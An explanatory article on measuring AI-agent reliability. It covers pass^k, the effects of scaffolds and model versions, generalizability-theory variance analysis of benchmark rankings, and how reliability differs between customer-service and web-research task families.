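# How Far Findings About AI-Agent Reliability Carry Over to Other Tasks and Later Dates

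## What an agent reliability score measures

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it take actions with tools over many steps. Businesses use agents to answer customers, repair software and operate websites. Developers and outside researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. The score measures how the agent did on those tasks on that date, but anyone who plans to use the agent wants to know how it will do on their own work and whether it will still do as well in six months.

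Agent reliability means how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent performs, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, start from the older engineering sense of the word, in which a system is reliable if it keeps doing its job for a given length of time in a given set of conditions. An average success rate contains neither the period nor the conditions. (Reliability has other sides too, which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, split into twelve metrics.)

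### The parts of an agent

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a customer-service desk. Its retail half is an online shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 tools for looking things up and changing records, and it must follow a written policy. For example, a customer can exchange an order only after delivery. A second language model plays the customer. In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money. The correct outcome is to return only the water bottle. The agent passes if the database ends in exactly that state and the agent's messages contain the two sums Davis asked about.

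The model chooses each step. The scaffold is the software around the model that holds the instructions, provides the tools and turns the model's output into actions. The tools act on an environment, which here means the shop's records, policy and customers.

A real shop might test an agent like this in March and rely on the result in September. Every part of the setup can change in between, and the shop makes only some of those changes itself.

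| Part | In the March test | Possible change by September |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The version then behind the model's name | The name now leads to a newer version |
| Serving | One provider's hardware and default settings | The same model runs on other hardware or at lower numerical precision |
| Scaffold | One set of instructions, one rule for retrying failed calls | An engineer has rewritten the instructions |
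| Tools | A refund function that needs an order number | The function also needs a reason code |
| Environment | Spring catalogue, 30-day returns | New products, 14-day returns, more complaints about late parcels |
| Agent's memory | Empty | Notes from six months of conversations |

Pan and colleagues point out that a changed tool format or an updated document collection can undermine an otherwise capable model. They treat test results as evidence about one exact configuration, and that evidence may no longer hold when a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes.

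Some of the gap already exists on the day of the test. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinkingbox, a newer benchmark of the same type with 507 business tasks in areas such as retail, travel and car insurance. Its simulated customer is easier to deal with than real customers because it cooperates, sticks to one goal and does not deliberately misremember facts.

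### Four predictions

The shop could use its March score to predict four things, but the score is much better evidence for some than for others.

An agent that handled Davis's return once may not handle it again, and repeated attempts at the same task often reveal such failures. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop-computer work. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% all ten times. Chance in how a model picks its words explains only part of this gap. When the researchers removed that chance from three smaller open models, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for two of them and fell for the third, from 22% to 17%. All three models still solved far fewer tasks in every run than their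 average success rates might suggest. Results also depend on keeping the task exactly the same, since purely cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs from 61% to 56%.

**New tasks of the same family.** A task family is a group of tasks of one kind, such as customer service or web browsing. A score can be used to estimate reliability across a whole family if the tested tasks are treated as a sample from it. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy carry extra uncertainty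 from which questions happened to be in the test. More attempts at the same tasks do not reduce that uncertainty.

A customer-service test does not measure how reliably an agent repairs software, however many customers it simulates. Reliability can differ even between similar kinds of work. In Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 81% of attempts at the retail tasks and 50% of attempts at the travel bookings, although both used the same sandbox and the same type of simulated customer.

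A prediction for **a later date** can be combined with any of the other three, since the shop may care about old tasks, new tasks or a new line of work in September. The March data contain no observations from September, so using the score then assumes that nothing important in the table above has changed.

### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

Most reliability scores in this field use one of three measures. Let p be the probability that an agent succeeds on one attempt at a given task.

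- The success rate is the average of p across tasks.
- Pass@k is the share of tasks the agent is expected to solve at least once in k attempts. For one task it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- Pass^k (spoken "pass hat k") is the share of tasks the agent is expected to solve in every one of k attempts. For one task it equals p^k.

All three are equal when k = 1. Pass@k suits work such as programming, where automatic tests can pick out a successful attempt. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where each customer gets one attempt and the shop wants every attempt to succeed. Testers can't observe p directly, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. The standard estimate of pass^k for a task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. This is the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes.

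Agents with the same average score can differ in which tasks they complete reliably. For example, a hypothetical agent A might always complete refunds and never complete address changes, while agent B completes each kind of task half the time.

| | Refund | Address change | Success rate | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

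Agent B's pass^8 is one half to the eighth power, or 1 in 256. These two agents are the extreme cases. For any set of tasks, pass^k is lowest when every task is equally hard for the agent, and it then equals the average success rate raised to the power k. It is highest when the agent solves each task either always or never, and it then equals the average itself. An agent with a 50% average can therefore have a pass^8 anywhere from 0.4% to 50%.

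Real agents fall at different points between these extremes. In 2024 GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of attempts in the retail half of τ-bench. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, but Yao and colleagues measured a little under 25%. Li and colleagues ran two current models 20 times on every Thinkingbox task. GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3% and Kimi-K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, averaged 57.4%, but their pass^20 figures were 46.9% and 17.6%. (These pass^20 figures are a little high because Li and colleagues raised each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. Counting only the tasks with 20 successes gives 45.6% and 13.4%.) GPT-6 Astra solved 231 of the 507 tasks every time and 147 never, so it resembles Agent A. Kimi-K3 solved only 68 every time but failed every attempt on only 31. A business that can reliably check results and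 retry might well prefer Kimi-K3, whose pass@20 was 94%, compared with 71% for GPT-6 Astra.

An average success rate is therefore not enough to compute a reliability score for new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the rule of calculating the measure for each task and then averaging the results, weighting each task by its share of the work of interest. In their example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. If the harder task makes up three quarters of the work, the success rate is 35% and the rule gives a pass^8 of about 4.2%. Raising 35% to the eighth power would give 0.02%, which is too low by a factor of nearly 200. If the proportions are swapped, the same agent has a success rate of 65% and a pass^8 of 12.6%.

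So the shop can forecast September's pass^8 only if it knows what customers will ask for in September and how the agent does on each kind of request. Published scores seldom give enough information for such a forecast. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that many papers give only pass@1, too often from a single run. One run per task gives only a pass or a fail for each task, which is not enough to tell Agent A from Agent B. Milletarì and Kundu also derive formulas that separate the variance between runs from the variance due to the choice of tasks, but those formulas need repeated runs as well.

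The expression p^k also assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Runs may share a hidden condition, such as the state of a cache. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that such shared variation raises the all-success rate and lowers the at-least-once rate, compared with independent runs that have the same average. Eight attempts on one afternoon all use the provider's service as it was that afternoon. If the service varies from week to week, pass^8 measured within single afternoons will tend to overstate how consistent the agent is over half a year.

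### What a model's name leaves out

A test report normally identifies the model by name. The name leads to an endpoint, an address where one provider serves that model. The provider is the company that runs the model and sells access to it, which may not be the company that trained it. Some names refer to a snapshot, a dated version meant to stay fixed. Others are aliases, which the provider may point to a newer version.

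Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offered both a fixed name and a moving one for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The name claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 referred to one snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the latest one. Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release, and it recommended the dated names for commercial use. A company that tested the alias in March could therefore have been running a different model by September without changing its settings. However, a name without a date is not always an alias. Names from the 4.6 generation onward carry no date, but a name like claude-sonnet-4-6 still refers to one fixed snapshot. Anthropic describes the belief that such a name moves with new releases as a common misconception.

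Fixing the snapshot settles which trained model answers. Anthropic states in *Choosing a model* that snapshots with the same date are identical on all platforms and do not change. But an agent's actions also depend on the software and services around the model, as Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*. Microsoft's Azure service may block a request under its content policy, and a test that checks only final answers will count the block as the model's failure. Different inference engines (the programs that run a model) can produce different outputs from the same weights and input, and in an agent, one such difference can change the next tool call and every step after it. Providers also accept different formats for describing a tool. OpenAI's strict mode requires developers to mark every field as required, for instance, and Google's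 Gemini supports only part of the common standard, so a tester may have to describe the same refund function in two ways.

Li and colleagues record how they accessed the models. They reached the Azure-hosted models through one dated version of Microsoft's interface and ran the Qwen models on their own machines with the vLLM engine. Their score for Qwen3.8-27B applies to that setup, and another provider's endpoint under the same name would be a different system to test.

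### Agent performance as several targets

Zhu and colleagues conclude more broadly that "LLM agent performance" refers to several different quantities. Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on one benchmark. If both ran in the same scaffold under the same conditions, the gap is evidence about the models, given that scaffold. If each ran in an agent tuned by its own team, the gap is evidence about two complete agents, and the lower-scoring agent may contain the better model. If the testers deliberately varied the conditions, they were studying robustness, which is whether a result holds across those conditions.

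Two decisions determine which of these a score measures. One, which Zhu and colleagues call the candidate boundary, is what counts as part of the thing being tested. The other, the condition policy, is whether the testers hold everything outside that boundary constant or vary it according to a plan. Rewriting the instructions is a fair robustness test for a model because the instructions lie outside it. But the instructions are part of a complete agent, so rewriting them produces a new agent that the old score doesn't describe.

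Zhu and colleagues propose separate rankings for models and for complete agents, in answer to the objection that a shared scaffold would deny credit to people who build better scaffolds. They accept a second objection, that testers should use the agents businesses actually run, when the goal is to choose an agent to deploy. But a scaffold built around one model may suit a rival badly, so swapping in the rival measures its fit with the scaffold as much as the model itself.

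Zhu and colleagues' argument concerns what scores mean and includes no new measurements. They say it holds whether models or scaffolds account for more of the variation in scores. That seems logically right, though a buyer could reasonably ignore the distinction if the scaffold hardly mattered in practice, which only experiments can settle. By their argument, the shop's March score describes a complete agent under one fixed set of conditions. Relying on it in September is a claim about robustness, which they would accept only for conditions that the testers had declared and tried.

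## What measurement theory says about carrying a score to new conditions

School testing has the same problem. A pupil writes one essay on one topic for one examiner, and the school wants to know how well the pupil writes in general. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam developed generalizability theory to address this problem and set it out in a 1972 book. Most of the research behind it dates from the 1960s (Brennan and Liao, 2020, *Generalizability Theory References*).

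Testers first choose the object of measurement, meaning the things they want to compare, such as pupils or AI models. They then list the conditions that could have been different without making the score less useful, such as the topic, the examiner or the day. The object's average score over all acceptable conditions is its universe score. A test covers only a few of those conditions, so its reliability depends on how accurately testers can generalize from them to the rest.

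*Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) illustrates the arithmetic with a study of 20 disaster survivors. Two interviewers spoke to each survivor, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. Lasting differences between survivors produced a variance of 1.84. A survivor could also seem anxious to one interviewer and calm to the other, which added 1.82. Raters' differing reactions to particular survivors added 0.27, and a residual of 1.58 covered everything else. The generalizability coefficient is the lasting variance divided by the sum of the lasting and condition-specific variance. With one interviewer and one rater, it is 1.84 / (1.84 + 1.82 + 0.27 + 1.58), or 0.33.

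Using two interviewers and two raters raises the coefficient to 0.56, because averaging shrinks each mismatch. With a single interviewer, even unlimited raters could raise it only to 1.84 / (1.84 + 1.82), or 0.50, because they would all be scoring the same person's interviews.

A coefficient like this describes measurement reliability, which is how much a ranking would stay the same if the tester drew a new set of conditions. This is a property of the test, so an agent that behaves erratically could still have a very stable place near the bottom of a ranking.

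### The formula for a ranking of models

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply the theory to AI agents. Their main object of measurement is the language model, and the conditions are benchmarks, the tasks within each benchmark, and scaffolds. Suppose a tester uses b benchmarks, t tasks from each and s scaffolds, and runs every model on every combination. If V stands for variance, the reliability of the resulting ranking is

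V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × benchmark)/b + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(model × benchmark × scaffold)/(b·s) + V(model × task)/(b·t) + V(residual)/(b·t·s)]

| Term | Meaning | Invented size | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Differences between models that last across all conditions | 1 | Nothing; this is the signal |
| Model × benchmark | A model does unusually well or badly on one benchmark | 1 | More benchmarks |
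| Model × scaffold | A model suits one scaffold better than another | 0.5 | More scaffolds |
| Model × benchmark × scaffold | A pairing of model and scaffold works on one benchmark but not on another | 0.5 | More benchmarks or scaffolds |
| Model × task | A model does unusually well or badly on one task | 1 | More tasks or benchmarks |
| Residual | Everything else, including luck in a single run | 3.29 | More of any of the three |

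Task difficulty that is the same for every model has no term here, because it lowers all the models' scores together and doesn't change their order. Each run ends in a pass or a fail, so Hardy and colleagues model the log-odds of success and use the standard residual variance on that scale, which is π²/3, or about 3.29.

The number of tasks appears only in the last two terms, so adding tasks can shrink only those two. The table uses invented sizes to show how much this matters.

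| Design | Denominator | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One scaffold, one benchmark, 100 tasks | 3.043 | 0.33 |
| One scaffold, one benchmark, unlimited tasks | 3.000 | 0.33 |
| One scaffold, ten benchmarks, ten tasks from each | 1.693 | 0.59 |
| Two scaffolds, ten benchmarks, five tasks from each | 1.428 | 0.70 |

Every design except the one with unlimited tasks uses 100 runs per model. Increasing the number of tasks from 100 to infinity improves reliability by less than 0.005, but spreading the same 100 tasks over ten benchmarks nearly doubles it. With a single scaffold, reliability cannot exceed 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67, regardless of the number of benchmarks or tasks.

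These results assume that the benchmarks and scaffolds in the test resemble random draws from the ones the tester cares about. They also depend on the object of measurement. If the shop only wants to rank complete agents, a good match between model and scaffold counts as signal.

### How much scaffolds change the order of models

Experiments that run the same models in several scaffolds suggest that the real scaffold terms can be large, so the ceiling may matter in practice. However, some of a scaffold's effect leaves the models' rankings unchanged.

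In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), three models attempted 15 of τ-bench's retail tasks in each of four scaffolds. The same scaffold came last for all three models, which lost between 20 and 27 percentage points compared with their best scaffold. A loss that all the models share changes the scores but not the order. (With 15 tasks, none of these losses was statistically significant by itself.)

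Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found that scaffolds also affect models differently. They ran five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks, and added two scaffolds from the models' own developers. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in the OpenHands scaffold and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In PI, a leaner scaffold, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Each task counted once, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be chance. But chance is a much less likely explanation for the 24-task change in the gap, from Claude leading by 5 to GPT leading by 19.

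The run logs show some possible causes. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes can block the whole run. GPT set its own limits on most commands and did well in PI. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical failures, which ended 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 had kept sending the same incomplete edit command. Kimi did best in another scaffold, openJiuwen, on all three benchmarks, so that match between model and scaffold held across benchmarks. For the other four models, the best scaffold depended on the benchmark, so the three-way term in the formula is probably not negligible either.

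*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 52,168 runs on six benchmarks. The rankings of scaffolds changed with the model and the benchmark, although one scaffold, OpenCode, was consistently best on average across the models tested. Such comparisons may partly measure how well each scaffold was connected to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

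### Estimates from 22 benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues estimated the variances from 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. Nearly all the runs (29,923) come from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), Princeton University's public record of agent tests. These runs cover 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model. The other 13 benchmarks come from the Harbor Index, a small collection of difficult tasks. Hardy and colleagues used them only to check the results on combining benchmarks, so the estimates for single benchmarks cover only the nine from HAL.

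| HAL benchmark | Kind of work | Tasks | Reliability of model ranking | Same, with unlimited tasks | Reliability of ranking of complete agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published results | 45 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 65 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Data analysis | 102 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| τ-bench Airline | Customer service | 50 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
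| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Software repair | 50 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| USACO | Competitive programming | 307 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 165 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| AssistantBench | Web research | 33 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Using live websites | 300 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

In the same runs, the rankings of complete agents are very reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99, while the reliability of the rankings of the underlying models ranges from 0.15 to 0.84. Differences between scaffolds count as signal when complete agents are ranked. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that a change of scaffold moved one model's HAL score on SWE-bench Verified Mini by nearly 48 points. HAL often pairs a general-purpose scaffold with one made for the benchmark, which probably makes complete agents easier to tell apart.

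The high figures are the relevant ones for the shop because it has to choose a complete agent. If it compared several agents in March, their ranking would probably hold on new tasks written the same way as the old ones. The figures are not evidence that the ranking would hold on a different benchmark or with a rewritten scaffold.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two scaffolds, drawn at random, would agree about the models on the same tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimate was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web. The choice of scaffold also affected which tasks an agent solved. Across the benchmarks, there was an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varied more with the scaffold than with the model. A new scaffold could therefore leave the average score unchanged but cause the agent to fail at refunds it used to handle.

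Adding tasks would make the model rankings only slightly more reliable. With unlimited tasks, reliability would rise by at most 0.097, on τ-bench Airline, which has only 50 tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300, it would rise by 0.005.

The exact figures are uncertain because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds each ran on only one benchmark. The 95% interval for agreement between scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Shavelson and Webb call variance estimates the Achilles heel of the theory because small samples make them unstable. The log-odds scale can also make a benchmark look more reliable than it is. Every model scored below 10% on SciCode, so its high reliability partly reflects differences of a few percentage points. A well-made benchmark can still get a low figure because leading models now perform similarly, which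 leaves smaller differences to measure. The same benchmark might rank a more varied group of models well.

### Combining benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all nine HAL benchmarks together. For a fixed number of tasks, the projected reliability of a model ranking rose from about 0.44 when all the tasks came from one benchmark to 0.75 when they came from nine. The estimated variances, rounded, are 0.61 for lasting differences between models, 0.27 for model × benchmark, 0.13 for model × scaffold and 0.30 for model × benchmark × scaffold. With one scaffold and unlimited tasks, the formula gives a reliability of 0.46 for one benchmark and 0.76 for nine. Nearly all the improvement comes from using nine benchmarks, which divides the 0.27 and the 0.30 by nine.

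Broad testing can also be cheaper. The full set of HAL tests cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, which is 83% less. But the benchmarks are not interchangeable, because CORE-Bench Hard separates the models best. Without it, the lasting differences between models fell below twice the size of the error, the low end of the researchers' reference range.

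They then checked the combined ranking against four benchmarks left out of the fit: BFCL v4, Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Verified and τ²-bench Core. HAL contains smaller, related benchmarks for the last two, so they removed those before comparing. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. The fitted model's ranking had an average tau of 0.79 with the four benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for a ranking by simple average score.

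The fitted ranking did better on all four external benchmarks, which is encouraging, but all four 95% intervals for its advantage included zero. SWE-bench Verified shared 20 models with HAL, while the other three benchmarks shared only six or seven. The external benchmarks also date from the same period as HAL, so the check covers new tasks but not later dates.

### Rankings, scores and repeated runs

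A business often needs more than a ranking. A shop may require an agent that handles 95% of returns correctly, and the better of two agents may still fall short of that. When a decision depends on the score itself rather than the rank, effects shared by all the agents also count as error. Harder tasks or a worse scaffold can push every agent below 95% without changing their order.

Hardy and colleagues also calculated this absolute reliability, on the ordinary percentage scale. It was lower than the ranking's reliability on each of the nine benchmarks, and near zero on several. They conclude that the HAL data cannot support reliable absolute scores for models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found the same contrast by another method, using eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds. When the scaffolds were new or the data came from a later period, small subsets of tasks could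 still predict the order of agents, but they predicted the agents' scores less well. This supports using old tasks to rank new agents, but it doesn't show that an old agent still performs as it did when its score was published.

The analysis also does not measure consistency between runs, which is mainly what pass^k measures. A HAL ranking can therefore be highly reliable even if none of its agents performs reliably from run to run. HAL rarely contains repeated runs of one model in one scaffold on one task, so the analysis cannot separate luck in a single run from the rest of the residual. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes the same limitation for benchmarks in which a language model grades the answers, and uses three runs of each combination to avoid it.

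### A single test date

Hardy and colleagues' formulas have no term for time. The omission is not inherent in the theory, since the 1972 book included "the particular moment of testing" among the conditions that a decision maker would normally be willing to change. Adding dates to the formula is simple. If the tester spreads the runs over d dates, the denominator gains the term V(model × date)/d. This is the variance from models being unusually good or bad on particular dates, for example because a provider has changed the service behind one of them. (Dates could also interact with benchmarks and scaffolds, which would add further terms.)

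With one test date, d equals 1, so V(model × date) stays at its full size. Adding more tasks, benchmarks or scaffolds cannot reduce it, because t, b and s do not appear in that term.

A tester who collects data on only one date also could not detect the problem. Suppose a provider's fault makes one model worse all day. The fault affects every run of that model, on every task and in every scaffold, so the data look the same as if the model were weaker. The tester would therefore count the model × date variance as lasting variance between models. In the invented example, if V(model × date) is 0.5, the tester would estimate the lasting variance as 1.5 when it is really 1.

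| Test on one date | Reliability the tester would calculate | Reliability for other dates |
|---|---|---|
| One scaffold, ten benchmarks, ten tasks from each | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| One scaffold, ten benchmarks, unlimited tasks | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Unlimited scaffolds, benchmarks and tasks | 1.00 | 0.67 |

In the last design, the test seems perfect even though a third of the variance in its scores comes from the date. The same would happen in a ranking of complete agents, so the figures of 0.94 to 0.99 don't measure whether the ranking will last until September.

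Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, illustrates the "problem of one" with an exam that has a single essay topic. The formulas count differences in how well the topic suits each pupil as signal instead of error, which makes the exam look more reliable than it is. A larger sample does not help, and neither does averaging several single-topic studies, because every study contains the same mistake. An extra study, possibly a small one, can help if the same pupils write on at least two topics. For agents, the equivalent is to run the same models again on another date.

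Briggs and Alzen (2019), in *Making Inferences about Teacher Observation Scores over Time*, also treat the date as a hidden condition, in this case the date of a classroom visit used to score teachers. If some teachers happen to have a good day when the observer comes, their scores will make this look like a lasting difference in skill. Briggs and Alzen say that the effect may be small, but that hardly anyone has measured it. Experiments are also needed to measure V(model × date) for AI agents, and the 0.5 above is only an illustration.

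Dividing by d also assumes that the test dates are interchangeable, like random draws from a pool. That is reasonable for a service that is slightly better on some days than on others, but not when the thing being measured has a trend. Briggs and Alzen point out that if teachers improve during the year, later visits will produce higher scores, and the usual analysis will wrongly treat that improvement as random error. They fitted a separate trend for each teacher instead, but this needed a lot of data. Even with eight visits over two years, the estimates of teachers' growth rates had a reliability of only 0.38.

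An agent's performance is likely to show trends and sudden steps as well as day-to-day variation. It can jump on the day a model alias is switched to a new model. Popular scaffolds release more than two new versions a day, according to research cited in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, so a scaffold tested in March may have hundreds of changes by September. If the effects of such changes accumulate, as in a random walk, performance will tend to differ more between distant dates than between close ones. Five tests in one week of March and five spread over six months would both give d = 5 in the formula, but the first set would be much weaker evidence about September.

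## How reliability differs between task families

An online shop that trusts an agent to handle returns may want to give it other work, such as researching suppliers on the web. The variance analysis of leaderboards does not cover whether an agent that behaves consistently in one kind of work also behaves consistently in another.

For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a team at Princeton University tested agents built on 15 models with two benchmarks. One was the airline half of τ-bench, in which agents change bookings for a simulated customer. The other was GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning.

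### Twelve measures of reliability

The team looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control define reliability, and found four recurring dimensions. Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it copes when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can recognize when it is likely to fail, and safety is how much harm its failures do. The team then defined twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

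| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Agreement between runs of a task on success or failure |
| Consistency | Action mix | Similarity of the types of action in different runs |
| Consistency | Action order | Similarity of the order of those actions |
| Consistency | Resources | Stability of costs such as time and money |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected tool failures, divided by normal accuracy |
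| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with altered data and tool formats |
| Robustness | Prompts | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success received higher confidence than a failure, over all such pairs |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
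| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of violations |

The outcome metric for one task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, p is 0.8 and the score is (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. Three successes out of five give 0.04. Five successes give 1, and so do five failures, because an agent that always fails is as consistent as one that always succeeds. The metric therefore means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

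A small number of runs also inflates the scores of erratic agents. An agent with an even chance of success on every run should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, and its average score would be 0.2.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. The team left safety out because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure. The Brier score depends partly on accuracy, although the team describes the metrics as independent of it. An agent that always reports 90% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.83 if it succeeds 80% of the time and 0.59 if it succeeds half the time. Better accuracy can therefore account for part of any rise in overall reliability.

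### How the team tested the agents

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 GAIA questions and 26 τ-bench tasks, and the protocol called for five runs of each. Where a model allowed it, the team set the temperature to zero to remove deliberate randomness from word choice. Any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences in the provider's hardware.

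To test robustness to wording, the team had GPT-4o write five versions of each instruction, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The versions were supposed to keep the meaning, but some may have changed the difficulty. For example, one GAIA question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A published rewording names Paris instead, which removes two steps of reasoning.

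The environment test changed formats and left the content alone. For example, a field called flight_number became flightNumber, and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM.

The fault test injected problems such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of calls, but the published pseudocode implies that only about 2% of calls would return a failure to the agent. The test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, and a failure reaches the agent only if all three retries fail (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 2%).

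After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o read the records of the runs and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

### Results that depended on the benchmark

| Finding | τ-bench airline | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability of newer models | Moderate gains | Almost no gains |
| Calibration | Improved | Improved |
| Discrimination | Improved | Flat, or worse in some of the newest models |
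| Outcome consistency | Low for many models | Low for many models |
| Faults and altered formats | Little effect on most models | Little effect on most models |
| Reworded instructions | Small losses for most leading models | Large losses for several models |
| Rule violations | Fewer in newer models | Rare throughout |

Calibration is the clearest improvement that appears on both benchmarks. Older models often gave high confidence estimates for tasks they then failed, while newer ones, especially Claude models, give estimates much closer to their real success rates. The team thinks post-training has become better at reducing overconfidence.

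But a calibrated agent may still be unable to flag its failures. If it succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but the shop learns nothing about which orders to check. Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, and the two benchmarks differ on this measure. The team suggests that τ-bench's simulated customer gives the agent useful hints about whether it has done the right thing. An agent on the open web gets no such feedback.

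However, the improvement on τ-bench began from a very low level. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the 15 agents still average only about 0.55, compared with 0.72 on GAIA. The team also checked whether agents could raise their accuracy by declining the tasks they were least sure of. On τ-bench, most did no better than if they had declined tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 improved modestly.

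The team explains the wording results similarly. A reworded airline request on τ-bench still leads to one of a few valid sequences of tool calls, so a slight misreading has little effect. On GAIA, the same misreading can start a different web search, and each later step builds on that search. Gemini 2.5 Pro is one exception to the pattern, keeping 82% of its accuracy on GAIA and 79% on τ-bench.

Agents also used more erratic amounts of time and money on GAIA, where the resource metric averages 0.67, against 0.82 on τ-bench. On both benchmarks they chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. (The two action metrics use different mathematical distances, so the size of that gap has no simple meaning.)

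Larger models were not more consistent, and smaller ones often matched or beat them. The team suspects that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a task.

GAIA sorts its questions into three levels of difficulty, so reliability can be compared within one task family. Costs became less predictable on harder questions for most models. Outcome consistency fell with difficulty for some models and rose for others, probably because an agent that nearly always fails the hardest questions looks consistent. Robustness to faults and altered formats had no clear relation to difficulty.

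The team's general explanation for the weaker progress on GAIA is its lack of structure. τ-bench is a closed simulation with a fixed set of tools, while GAIA requires agents to use the internet. The team allows that the difficulty of the benchmarks or the testing method may also contribute. The study's design cannot separate these causes, because the scaffold changed along with the kind of work. The τ-bench scaffold simply passed tool calls back and forth, while the GAIA scaffold was general-purpose and included a browser and a code interpreter.

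The near-perfect results for faults and formats are also weaker evidence than they look because, as the team points out, its tests left out database migrations, new tool versions and changes in document layout, which agents meet in real use.

### Whether one benchmark predicts the other

The team maintains Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which includes all 15 models. It describes reliability as highly dependent on task type and warns that scores from a single benchmark can mislead.

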